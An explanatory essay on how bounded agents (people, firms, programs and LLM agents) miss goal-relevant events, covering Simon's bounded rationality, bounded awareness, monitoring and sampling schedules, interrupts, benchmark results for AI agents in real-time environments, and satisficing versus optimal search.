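# Blind spots in bounded agents: how relevant events go unnoticed and how the gaps can be detected

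## Bounded agents and the ways they fail to notice

A bounded agent has too little time, memory, computation or perception to take in everything relevant to its goals. People, animals, firms and computer programs are all bounded agents. Such an agent can attend to only part of its situation at once, so things that matter to it can happen without it noticing, often with no sign afterwards that it missed anything. Economists, psychologists, logicians and computer scientists have studied how this happens, usually under different names.

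### Why every agent leaves something out

Traditional economics assumed an agent who would rarely miss a relevant event. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes this "economic man" as someone who knows the relevant aspects of his environment, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action will take him highest on his own scale. Formally, he has a set A of possible actions, a set S of possible outcomes, a payoff V(s) for each outcome s, and, for each action a, the set of outcomes that might follow. He considers all of these and chooses, for example, the action with the highest expected payoff. To do that he must be able to specify every outcome exactly, which, Simon observed, leaves no room for unanticipated consequences.

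Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in situations of any complexity. In chess, he estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, so a player who examines a hundred of them has looked at one in 10²². Simon therefore added to the model a smaller set of actions that the organism "considers" or "perceives", which may omit much of what is objectively open to it. He also treated the agent's own limits as part of the problem it faces, because an organism's computing speed restricts its choices just as its running speed does.

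*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to think that even a very large brain or computer would not remove the difficulty. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of her environment, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She also cannot store a complete model of herself, since the model would have to be as big as she is and still fit inside her. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) makes the related point that no observer's measurements can distinguish all the present states of a system that includes the observer.

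*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the size claim. It represents an agent as an automaton running on a finite patch of an unbounded computational world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change according to their neighbours. Because the patch has finitely many states, the automaton cannot produce some patterns of input and output. It also has only a partial view of the world beyond the patch. A bigger patch gives the agent more capacity, but both limits remain because the patch is still finite.

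*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) puts a number on the limit. Write H_t for everything the agent has observed up to time t, and U_t for its internal state at that time. The constraint is

I(H_t ; U_t) ≤ c

where I is mutual information, the amount that the state reveals about the history, and c is the agent's capacity. If the history contains more than c bits of information, the state has lost some of it. Note that c measures only what the agent can retain. An event that it never observed does not enter H_t in the first place.

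An agent smaller than its world must leave something out, but what it leaves out may not matter. A thermostat is tiny compared with the house, yet it measures everything its job requires. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent could know the true physics and initial conditions of its world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly, so it could still miss a puddle in its path. Whether such gaps are harmful depends on the agent's goals and on how it uses its limited capacity.

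### Goal-relevant events and blind spots

An event is goal-relevant for an agent if taking it into account would change what the agent ought to do, given its own goals. Let V(a) be the payoff to expect from action a on everything the agent has taken into account, and V(a | E) the payoff to expect once it takes event E into account as well. Then E is goal-relevant when the best action by V(a | E) differs from the best action by V(a). If a₀ is the action the agent picks without considering E, the cost of missing E is

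max_a V(a | E) − V(a₀ | E).

Whether an event is goal-relevant depends as much on the agent's options as on its goals. A leaking pipe is goal-relevant to someone who can close the valve or call a plumber. If they can do neither, they may still mind the leak a good deal, but noticing it would not change what they should do.

A blind spot is a class of goal-relevant events that an agent systematically fails to take into account, usually without knowing it. A single missed event is an oversight. Every agent has oversights, so one is only weak evidence of a blind spot.

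One source of such patterns is sequential observation, in which an agent checks sources of information one at a time and leaves the others unwatched. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) described the central nervous system as a serial processor serving an organism with many needs in a world of unpredictable threats. He argued that such an organism needs two mechanisms: one to end work on a goal, so that no goal monopolises the processor, and one to interrupt that work when something urgent comes up. If the interruption fails, the organism carries on with what it was doing.

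### Five ways to miss a leaking valve

An inspector is responsible for ten machines in a factory. One morning a valve leaks and floods the floor, and she has done nothing about it. Her inaction has at least five possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

She may have been at another machine. If she spends five minutes at each, a full round takes fifty minutes, and each machine goes unwatched for forty-five of those minutes. This can happen even if her knowledge and priorities are sound. She needs a faster round, a colleague, or a sensor that rings a bell when the floor gets wet.

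An inspector may miss a fault because she stops looking too soon. Suppose she finds a worn belt at the third machine, writes it up and goes to lunch, satisfied that she has found the day's fault. Searching until something meets a set standard and then stopping is called satisficing. If she always walks the same route and stops at the first fault, she needs to change her rule for stopping, because a faster round will not help.

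She may instead have decided long ago that valves were not worth checking. If valves leak once in thirty years and checking them takes an hour a day, she is right to skip them and clean up when one leaks. If she is wrong, she needs evidence about how often valves leak, and she won't get it on her rounds because she doesn't look at valves. She has to get it from maintenance records, or by occasionally checking valves even though her policy is to skip them.

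It is also possible that she saw the puddle but didn't report it because her manager had asked only for ten temperatures. In that case, looking more wouldn't help. The manager could add a line to the form for anything else she notices, or tell her what the temperatures are for. Psychologists have found that a narrow task can even keep people from noticing things in the first place. Many people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

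Finally, it may never have occurred to her that valves of this type can leak. She can look straight at a damp joint without suspecting a leak. More time and more rounds won't help until somebody gives her the idea. Asking her "could that valve be leaking?" would give it to her, so her condition is hard to test by questioning. Logicians and economists call this condition unawareness and have a formal account of it.

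In each of these cases, the manager sees a wet floor and no entry in the log. Ordering more frequent rounds fixes the problem only if the inspector was at another machine. The explanations can also combine, since an inspector who considers valves unimportant is more likely to stop before she reaches them.

### What does not count as a blind spot

Suppose the inspector wonders whether the valve is leaking and puts the chance at one in ten. She is uncertain about the leak, but she is considering it. She can therefore weigh the walk across the hall against the risk of a flood, though she may do so badly.

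Forgetting is different because the agent registered the event and then lost it. *Executive Control*, a textbook chapter on task switching, describes an air-traffic controller in Los Angeles in 1991 who positioned a plane on an active runway, turned to several unrelated matters, and never came back to move it. Another plane then received clearance to land on that runway. The controller knew what a plane on a runway meant, and a timely reminder would have been enough. The boundary between forgetting and a blind spot is not perfectly sharp, since an agent that lost track of its unfinished tasks after every interruption would have something very like a blind spot for them.

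Indifference is an easier case. If the inspector's goals have nothing to do with paint, she misses nothing relevant by ignoring the peeling paint on the machines.

Motivated self-deception is the hardest to separate from the other failures. The inspector might avoid the valves because a leak would mean reporting a friend. She avoids the evidence because she wants a particular answer, so more information may only give her more to avoid. Bazerman and Chugh (2006) argue in *Decisions Without Blinders* that, after the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration similarly conducted a "motivated search" for links between Iraq and terrorism, and that information against the favoured view went unnoticed. They class this as a failure to seek information, but it may be better to treat it separately because its remedy has to address the motive.

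In practice it can be very difficult to tell whether someone failed to see something or had a reason not to look. Bazerman and Sezer (2016) point out in *Bounded awareness* that in many business scandals the people around the perpetrators could have recognised the misbehaviour but failed to notice it. Presumably some did not see it and others had reasons not to look. Changing the incentives would not show which was which. A bonus for every leak found would lead the inspector who was protecting her friend to check the valves, but it would have the same effect on one who had honestly judged them not worth her time.

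### Two hard cases

An agent can knowingly leave a source unwatched without having a blind spot. Suppose the inspector is short of time and knowingly skips machine seven. If she has allowed for what might go wrong there, and is roughly right about how likely and how serious it would be, she has taken those events into account without observing them. But if she considered that the machine might stop and never considered that it might leak onto the wiring of machine eight, she has a blind spot. Knowing that she skipped the machine gives her some protection, but much less than knowing what might happen there.

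The other hard case is an agent that notices an event but misjudges its importance. The inspector sees the puddle and takes it for condensation. If she considered a leak and thought it unlikely, she made an error of judgement. If she never considered a leak, she noticed the puddle but failed to take the leak into account, and if she does this with every puddle, she has a blind spot for leaks. The same distinction applies to consequences. If she recognises the leak but underestimates the repair bill, she has only made a poor estimate.

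This result is slightly uncomfortable because her behaviour is the same either way. The definition depends on what entered the agent's reasoning, which an outsider often has to guess.

### Bounded awareness

In the best-known attempt to treat these failures together, Chugh and Bazerman (2007) use the term "bounded awareness" for cases in which people fail to see, seek, use or share information that is highly relevant, easy to get and easy to perceive. They compare it with Simon's bounded rationality, which they present as a limit on how well people compute. They object that economists and psychologists had both assumed that people at least perceive the information in front of them accurately. Bazerman and Chugh add that most people fail to bring the right information to mind at the right moment even when they have ample time and a manageable amount of material, so the problem is not information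 overload.

Bazerman and Chugh illustrate failing to see with a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. The error rate was 7% when the experimenters told participants that half the bags would contain dangerous objects, and 30% when they told them that only 1% would. Failing to share is common in teams, whose members tend to discuss what everybody already knows and keep to themselves what only they know.

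Chugh and Bazerman's main example of failing to seek information is the space shuttle Challenger. Before the launch in January 1986, the decision makers examined seven earlier flights with damage to the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, and found no clear connection with temperature. They did not look up the temperatures for the seventeen flights without damage. Chugh and Bazerman say that an analysis of all twenty-four would have put the chance of a malfunction above 99%. The 2006 article gives the same figure as the probability of disaster, which is a much stronger claim, since seven flights had already survived O-ring damage. The launch was also the coldest in the programme's history, so any such figure extrapolates beyond the data. These problems with the figure do not excuse the decision, because the seventeen temperatures were available and bore directly on the question.

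The evidence on failing to use information is more ambiguous. In the "Acquiring a Company" problem, a firm is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, with every value equally likely, and half as much again to the buyer. The owners know the value and the buyer does not. Suppose the buyer offers X. The owners accept only if the firm is worth X or less to them, so when they accept it is worth X/2 on average, and to the buyer

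1.5 × X/2 = 0.75X.

The buyer loses a quarter of the price on average, whatever the offer, so the buyer should offer nothing. Yet the most common offers fall between $50 and $75, and typically fewer than one participant in ten offers $0. Participants who played for money and had many chances to learn did no better.

Chugh and Bazerman take this to show that people leave out information they are able to include, namely that the owners will accept only when the offer suits them. They note, correctly, that most people can follow the reasoning once they see it, but following a derivation is much easier than finding one. A participant who never thought about the owners' decision and one who thought about it but could not do the sum would both offer $60, so the experiment does not cleanly separate a limit on awareness from a limit on computation.

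The contrast with Simon is also less sharp than it looks. His 1955 model already included the set of actions that the organism "considers" or "perceives", and he allowed that set to be smaller than the set actually available. Chugh and Bazerman add the claim that the omitted information is often in plain view. That condition makes bounded awareness narrower than the idea of a blind spot. Bounded awareness covers the inspector who ignores the puddle in front of her, but not the one at the far end of the hall, since nobody can readily perceive a leak from there. It is unclear whether it covers an inspector who sees the damp joint but lacks the idea of a leak.

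Chugh and Bazerman also claim that people overestimate their own awareness, and that this second error may be more dangerous than the first. Part of their evidence comes from the classroom, where they show students a film of a ball game, ask them to count the passes, and then ask whether anybody saw anything noteworthy. A few students mention a woman with an umbrella, and the rest scoff until they watch the film again. This shows people disbelieving that they have missed something, but it does not measure how much harm the disbelief does. Chugh and Bazerman also propose, though only as a suspicion, that people search too little precisely where the stakes are highest.

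## Missing events while looking elsewhere

The factory inspector can miss a leak because she is at another machine. How often this happens depends on how many machines she checks, how long she spends at each and how long a leak lasts.

### The chance of catching an event on a fixed round

Suppose an agent looks at N sources in a fixed order and spends a time s on each, so that a full round takes Ns. At one of the sources an event starts at a random moment and lasts for a time d. The agent catches the event if it starts during a look at that source, or if it starts less than d before the look and is still going on when the agent arrives. The starting moments that lead to a catch add up to s + d out of every Ns, so the chance of catching the event is

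(s + d) / (Ns),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

An inspector who checks ten machines in turn, spending one minute at each, catches 30% of leaks that last two minutes. If she spends two minutes at each machine, she catches only 20%. Her chance of being at the machine when the leak starts is one in ten either way, but the longer round makes her less likely to arrive before the leak stops.

Shorter looks therefore seem to be the answer, and with fifteen-second looks the formula gives 90%. But by then she is changing machines four times a minute, and walking takes time. If each change takes a time c, a round takes N(s + c) and the chance becomes

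(s + d) / (N(s + c)).

Shorter looks now help only if events last longer than a switch (d > c). Suppose the walk takes thirty seconds. Cutting each look from one minute to thirty seconds raises the inspector's chance of catching a two-minute leak from 20% to 25%. It lowers her chance of catching a fifteen-second leak from 8.3% to 7.5%, because she spends a larger share of each round walking. However short she makes her looks, her chance of catching the two-minute leak stays below d/(Nc), which is 40%.

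The formula also counts any overlap as a catch, but a very short look may not be enough to register anything. If the inspector needs a time m with a leak before she registers it, her chance of catching it falls to (s + d − 2m)/(N(s + c)), or to zero if her looks are shorter than m. If m is fifteen seconds, shortening her looks from one minute to fifteen seconds raises her chance of catching a two-minute leak from 17% to 23%, but shortening them any further reduces it to zero. Real perception has no such sharp cut-off, but it must require some minimum time.

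Two other assumptions matter in practice. The first is that events start at random times. A burglar who has watched a guard's fixed round for a week can time the break-in to avoid him, so the 30% chance of catching him no longer applies. This is one reason to make some checks at random times. The second assumption is that the evidence disappears when the event ends. A puddle outlasts the leak that made it, so d should be how long the puddle lasts. Making d longer, for instance by having each machine keep a log, is often easier than making the inspector walk faster.

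### How often to look at a moving dial

How often somebody must read a dial to keep track of a constantly moving pointer depends on how quickly the pointer swings back and forth. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a result in signal processing, if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second (its bandwidth), more than 2W regular readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. With fewer readings, a swing can pass unseen between them. An inspector who reads a pointer exactly once per swing finds it in the same place every time and may conclude that it isn't moving.

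In the 1960s John Senders, who studied how people work with machines, proposed that people monitoring instruments would look at each dial about 2W times a second, where W is the bandwidth of the dial's signal in hertz (cycles per second). *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts how he tested this. In the first experiment, published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over thirty days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, while a film camera recorded their eyes. The bandwidths ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz, and the number of glances per second at a dial closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44W. For the dial with the highest bandwidth, this line gives 1.6 glances a second, compared with the 1.3 Senders predicted.

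Further experiments from the same decade, which Senders reported in his 1983 thesis, fitted the theory less well. Five high-school students watched six dials with bandwidths (W) from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, and the fitted line for glances per second was 0.18 + 0.61W. The students looked at the fastest dial about half as often as predicted and at the slowest about three times as often. Senders suggested that they kept forgetting where the slow pointers were. They may also have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case W readings a second are enough. That would explain the fastest dial, which got 0.47 glances a second for a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, but not the slowest dial, or why the first group looked more often than the predicted 2W.

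Both tasks made the same total demand, since the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in each, which according to the theory requires 2.4 glances a second. On the fitted lines, the students with four dials made about 3.1 glances a second and the students with six made about 1.8. This comparison can't show whether spreading the same demand over more dials slows people down, because the students with four dials were also older and had thirty hours of practice, while those with six had at least ten.

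Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second, compared with twelve for Senders's film. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and had to press the spacebar at every crossing. A press within half a second counted as a catch. The students glanced at the dials at rates very close to those Senders had found, but they caught only about half of the crossings. On the slowest dial they caught 31%, although they looked at it more than twice as often as the theorem requires.

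The low score on the slowest dial is less surprising given that a sampling rate of 2W is enough to reconstruct the pointer's path only afterwards, once all the later readings are available. To press a key at the moment of crossing, a person must look at the right moment or predict the crossing, and sampling at 2W guarantees neither. Someone who needs to act on an event in time may have to look far more often than someone who only needs an accurate record.

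The students did not follow a regular schedule. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement drew their eyes even to dials that were usually slow. Senders had suspected something like this. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* describes a "conditional" model in Senders's thesis, alongside a periodic and a random one, but he could not record the dials and the eyes together. Eisma and colleagues think that people notice movement in peripheral vision and then look directly. Their students had practiced for only twenty seconds, on a single dial, but looked at the dials much as Senders's trained observers had, which suggests that they relied mostly on what the pointers were doing at the time. If so, people partly monitor dials they are not looking at, although the rotation formula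 assumes they don't.

The layout of the dials also mattered. When the fastest dials were in the middle of the display, the students adjusted their glances to bandwidth more than twice as strongly as when the fastest dials were far apart, and they caught 53% of crossings instead of 48%. The results for the layouts in between were uneven, but the direction of the effect fits the switching cost c in the formula.

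None of these experiments made one dial more important than another. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues studied forty pilots landing aircraft and treated frequent glances at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots may simply have looked most often at the instruments that moved fastest. Nobody had recorded the readings, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. A model that J. Carbonell published in 1966 includes both importance and speed. Because looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, the observer should next check the one with the highest chance of a crossing since the last look, multiplied by how serious that crossing would be.

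### When the best schedule drops a source

For some purposes, looking most often at whatever changes most often is the wrong policy, and the best schedule never looks at the fastest-changing source. The standard example comes from web crawlers, programs that keep local copies of web pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied how to keep such copies up to date, using data from 270 websites over more than four months.

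Suppose a page changes at random, λ times a day on average, and the crawler visits it f times a day at regular intervals. A time t after a visit, the copy is still current with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the gap of 1/f between visits gives the share of the time for which the copy is current, or its freshness:

(f/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/f)).

With one visit a day, a page that changes once a day has a freshness of 0.63, and a page that changes nine times a day has a freshness of 0.11. A crawler that can make only one visit a day should always visit the slower-changing page, because alternating between the two gives scores of 0.43 and 0.06, which add up to less than 0.63. It should start visiting the fast page only once it can make more than about 1.8 visits a day. Until then, another visit to the slow page adds more freshness, because a copy of the fast page goes out of date almost at once.

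If the aim is to catch as many events as possible, the crawler should visit pages in proportion to how often they change. When a page changes λ times a day and the crawler visits it f times a day, each visit finds something new with probability 1 − e^(−λ/f). The crawler therefore makes f(1 − e^(−λ/f)) discoveries a day on that page, which is λ times the page's freshness. With ten visits a day for the two pages, the crawler makes 6.3 discoveries a day if it visits the fast page nine times and the slow page once, compared with 5.1 if it splits the visits evenly. The even split keeps the copies fresher, with an average of 1.37 of the two copies current instead of 1.26. A search engine might reasonably prefer the even split, while a news agency might prefer the proportional one.

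Trying to catch as many events as possible can also lead an agent to stop watching a source. *Persistent Monitoring of Events with Stochastic Arrivals at Multiple Stations* (Yu, Karaman and Rus, 2013) describes a robot that watches several places for events. It knows how often the events occur on average but can't predict when they will happen, and it sees nothing while it travels. In the paper's example, a film-maker wants to record several species of bird, each of which appears at only one site. To get the most sightings, she would have to stay at the busiest site forever, so she would never see the other species.

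Yu and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the robot expect the same number of sightings at every station. If events at a station occur at rate λ and the robot waits there for a time t, it expects λt sightings, so it must wait longest where events are rarest. Multiplying every wait by the same factor keeps these numbers equal, so infinitely many schedules qualify. With longer waits, the robot spends a smaller share of each round travelling, but the gaps between sightings at each station are longer. The researchers choose the schedule that minimizes the longest expected gap, and prove that only one schedule does so for a given order of stations.

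The calculations above all require the agent to know how often each source changes. If its estimates are wrong, it may stop watching a source it should have kept. Economists have a broader theory of when to leave a source unwatched, which takes into account the effort that attention requires.

### Interrupts and what they miss

For the interrupts that Simon described in 1967 to work, something must monitor for urgent signals while the agent pursues another goal. He therefore supposed that a small amount of processing always runs alongside the main task and detects a few kinds of signal, such as a sudden loud noise or hunger pangs. Because these detectors do very little, an organism can run many of them at once. He connected this mechanism with emotions such as fear, which makes an animal drop what it is doing and deal with a threat.

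The benefit can be large. Suppose the inspector catches 30% of leaks on her rounds and installs floor sensors that detect 90% of leaks, whether or not she would have caught them herself. She now learns of 93% of leaks. The sensors don't detect overheating motors, which she still catches only if she happens to be there. A detector responds only to what it was built or evolved to detect, so interrupts protect an agent against dangers that it, its designer or its ancestors have already met. If the inspector makes fewer rounds because the alarms are quiet, she will catch fewer overheating motors than before.

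She could make the detectors more sensitive or add more kinds of detector, but then false alarms would interrupt her work. Web crawlers have the same problem when they receive signals that a page may have changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the crawling model to signals that are sometimes wrong, on the grounds that reliability is too strong an assumption.

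*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar arrangement in AI agents. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, normally reads, reasons and acts before it reads again. In the paper, several copies of a model run at once with shared memory. One copy quickly checks each new input and passes anything that looks important to another copy, which reasons at length in the background.

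One test used 34 tasks in which an agent reads a running computer system's logs and looks for faults such as memory leaks. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an agent that read everything before answering was right on 62% of the tasks, while an agent that worked in turns and used a quick check to skip unpromising passages was right on 26%. With a smaller model, skipping cut the score from 47% to 9%. A memory leak shows up as a slow trend, so probably no single passage looked worth reading. The parallel agent scored 56% with the larger model and needed fewer than half as many computing steps as the agent that read everything. The gap between 62% and 56% is only two tasks and could be chance, but the loss from skipping is too large to dismiss that way.

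Yakushev and colleagues also had to tell the agents to monitor only the use of resources such as memory. Without that instruction, the larger model spent so long on unrelated problems that it fell behind the logs and was right less than 10% of the time. The instruction helped the agents keep up but narrowed what they looked for, and a real system can fail in ways that the instructions don't cover.

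### AI agents in environments that keep changing

Most tests of AI agents pause the world while the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025), from Meta, introduced a platform for building simulated environments that keep running, and a set of tests called Gaia2. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in more detail. The agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages, shopping and taxis. People wrote 800 scenarios, and the researchers added 320 variations. The clock runs while the model generates its answer, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass while it is still reasoning.

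Two groups of scenarios are most relevant to missed events. In the Adaptability group, the agent has to change its plan because of something its own action led to, such as a friend replying to an invitation with a different time. In the Time group, the agent must act at a set moment or as soon as something happens. One task is to ask colleagues who is ordering a taxi and order one if nobody has answered after three minutes. The agent must usually act no more than five seconds early or 25 seconds late.

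The phone sends notifications only for a fixed list of events. By default, a new email or message triggers one, but a new product in the shop does not, so an agent waiting for a particular pair of shoes to appear there has to keep checking. Even notifications for listed events don't interrupt the model's reasoning, because they wait until it has finished its current step.

OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best overall score at 42%. It completed 69% of the scenarios that mainly required a sequence of actions and 40% of the Adaptability scenarios, but none of the Time scenarios. The best Time score was 8.5%, from the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. With more reasoning, GPT-5 did each piece of work more thoroughly but took too long for the Time scenarios. Its score on sequences of actions rose from 32% at the minimal setting to 69% at high, while its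 Time score fell from 5.2% at minimal to 2.3% at low and 0% at high.

Froger and colleagues then reran the Time scenarios without counting the time the models took to generate answers. GPT-5 at its highest setting rose from 0% to 34%, and the standard Claude 4 Sonnet from 8% to 27%. Slowness had therefore lowered both scores considerably, but even without it the models failed about two-thirds of the scenarios or more. It is unclear how many of those failures came from missing an event. An agent also fails if it notices the event and then does the wrong thing, and some scenarios require several actions at almost the same time, which is difficult because the test's set-up has agents take one action at a time.

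Later scores are higher, though hard to compare. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li et al., 2026) reports results for three newer models on four of the Gaia2 groups. Working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 38% of the Adaptability scenarios and 28% of the Time scenarios, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 28% and 25%. The scores differ by multiples of about three points, which suggests 32 scenarios per group, so small differences mean little. Two of the three models date from 2025, and the third, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is a light model built for speed, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

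Feng and colleagues focused mainly on teams in which one model, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to others. If a worker reports to the orchestrator only at the end of a task of H steps, and something goes wrong at a random step, the chance that the report arrives within δ steps of the problem is δ/H. This is the rotation formula with an instantaneous look once every H steps. They instead let a worker stop at any point and report a problem. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker, this raised the Adaptability score to 47% but left the Time score at 28%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the larger gain was on Time, from 25% to 38%.

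They also compared these reports with checks by the orchestrator every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent checks helped on the Adaptability scenarios but could interrupt the workers so often that the overall score fell. In a separate test, the researchers took away a tool while a worker was using it. When workers were free to report problems, the team recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. However, a missing tool is easy to report because the worker's next attempt to use it fails. A worker can't report a change it hasn't noticed, so the orchestrator will learn of that change only by checking.

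## Stopping the search when the result is good enough

An inspector has time to check ten machines, but she finds a worn belt on the third and stops because she has found what she was looking for. What she misses by stopping depends on her standard for a good enough result and on the order in which she checks the machines.

### Aspiration levels

In his 1955 paper, Simon suggested replacing the payoff V(s), which can take any value, with a payoff of 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. His example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. When an agent cares about several things it can't put on one scale, such as a job's salary and climate, each has its own aspiration level and an option must meet them all. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the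 first satisfactory one. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) notes that Simon introduced the word "satisficing" only in a follow-up paper in 1956.

Simon treated offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though any seller would prefer $25,000. One of his reasons was that a seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before she sees the next, so she may never have both in front of her.

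An agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller might start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in until somebody meets it, without calculating a probability. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can instead keep its aspiration level and look for options it had not considered. Simon described organisms that rely more on this second response as more persistent.

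### An organism with limited sight

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, considers how little an organism needs to know in order to survive. The organism wanders over a surface where a few scattered points hold food. Each point leads to d others, and the organism can see v moves ahead, so every move brings about d^v new points into view. It wanders at random until it sees food and then goes straight there. If it can last H moves without eating and needs v of them to reach food it has seen, it has H − v moves in which to spot some. When a fraction p of the points hold food, the chance that it starves before its next meal is

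(1 − p)^((H − v)d^v).

Suppose one point in 10,000 holds food and each point leads to ten others. The organism can see three moves ahead and has a hundred moves in which to spot food. Its chance of seeing food after any one move is less than one in ten, but its chance of starving before the next meal is only about 1 in 22,000. Over a thousand meals, the risk adds up to about 4%. If the organism can see only two moves ahead, its chance of starving before the next meal rises to 37%. Making food ten times rarer instead has the same effect. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows how much vision matters when resources are rare.

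In a short story Simon wrote about a similar situation, a man called Hugo lives among rooms connected by glass doors. When he is hungry, he looks through each door in turn, and if he sees no food, he walks into the next room and looks again. He usually sees a table of food within an hour or two.

The organism can also have several needs, such as food and water. It keeps a store of each and looks for whichever is running low, so it never has to work out how much water a given amount of food is worth. Radner, in *Satisficing*, analyses a similar rule for a manager with several activities. Each activity improves at an average rate g while she works on it and declines at an average rate h while she doesn't. She always works on whichever is doing worst, which Radner calls "putting out fires". She has some chance of keeping every activity above zero forever only if the sum of h/(g + h) over all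 the activities is less than 1. If each activity gains 4 points a week with her attention and loses 1 without it, she can manage four activities but not five.

Radner reports that if this rule gives the manager no chance of survival, no other rule does either. When it does give her some chance, another rule might give her a better one. To follow the rule, she has to know at all times how each activity is doing. She therefore has no blind spots about which activity is in trouble, whereas Simon's organism knows nothing of food beyond the points it can see.

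### How stopping creates a blind spot

A satisficing agent never examines the options that come after the one it accepts. If each option passes independently with probability q, the agent reaches option number k only when the first k − 1 have all failed, which has probability

(1 − q)^(k − 1).

Suppose the inspector starts at machine one each day and stops at the first fault. If each machine has a 20% chance of a fault on a given day, she reaches machine ten on only 13% of days. If she stops only for serious faults, and each machine has a 5% chance of one, she reaches it on 63% of days. With the higher aspiration level she checks more machines, but she passes over the minor faults on the way.

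The order in which she checks the machines matters as much as the standard. With the lower standard, she looks at about 4.5 machines a day. If she started at a random machine each morning and went round from there, she would still look at 4.5 a day, but each machine would be checked on 45% of days. She would miss just as many faults in total, but they would be spread across all the machines, so machine ten would no longer be a blind spot.

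A falling aspiration level makes the problem worse. After several weeks without a serious fault, the inspector may start to treat finding a loose screw as good enough. If she drops from the higher standard to the lower one, she goes from checking machine ten on most days to about once a week.

Simon's theory doesn't predict the order in which people search. He remarked that a chess player usually plays the first forced checkmate she finds, and that it is very hard to predict which one that will be because no theory predicts which moves she will examine first. Similarly, a manager who knows the inspector's standard but not her route can estimate how many faults the inspector misses, but not where they are.

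### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs?

Many economists think that satisficing adds nothing to the standard theory. They argue that if searching takes time or money, a rational agent will stop when looking further is no longer worth it. George Stigler made this argument influential in 1961, using the example of buying a used car.

Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, each new offer costs her 2 to obtain, and earlier offers stay open. If her best offer so far is x, another one will improve on it by an average of

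(100 − x)²/200.

The expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of 2 when x is 80, so she should take the first offer of 80 or more, which will take five offers on average. To an observer, she looks exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. If each offer cost 8, the level would fall to 60. Radner explains that taking the first offer at or above a fixed level is the best policy whenever the offers are independent draws from a known distribution and each costs the same.

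Simon had already made a similar calculation in the appendix to his 1955 paper, for a seller who must accept or refuse each day's offer on the spot. He showed that she should refuse any offer below the price she can expect if she waits. Suppose she has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. On the last day she must take whatever she is offered, which is 50 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything below 50. If she follows that rule, she can expect an average price of 62.5 by waiting past the first day, so on the first day she should refuse anything below 62.5.

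His objection was that she needs to know the distribution of offers on every later day, which real sellers don't know. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), repeated the point against Stigler, arguing that an agent would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex for it to optimise. The seller could try to learn the distribution, but then she has to decide how long to spend on that. Radner calls this a "regression", and argues that at some level it stops being useful to assume that the agent searches optimally.

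Even a perfect optimiser doesn't always have an aspiration level. Suppose the seller doesn't know whether she is in a poor town, where every offer is 50, or a rich one, where half the offers are 60 and half are 100. If her first offer is 50, the town is poor and she should accept. If it is 60, the town is rich and she should wait for 100. She therefore accepts 50 but refuses 60, so no single minimum offer can describe her choices. Radner notes that some fairly simple and plausible search problems are of this kind.

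Simon conceded that an agent that keeps adjusting its aspiration level might eventually choose as well as an optimiser who accounts for search costs. Until then, the two theories make different predictions. If sellers optimise, those with the same costs and information should hold out for the same price, and should change it as soon as they learn that conditions have changed. If they satisfice, the price should also depend on how their earlier searches went, and should change only gradually.

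Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car prices that partly supports both views. An equilibrium model of the market fits the average price and the spread of prices, but it does not predict how dealers price a particular car over time. Almost all dealers start high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sells, so two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer. But dealers cut their prices sooner in areas with more people and more competitors, which suggests that they have adapted the rule to their market.

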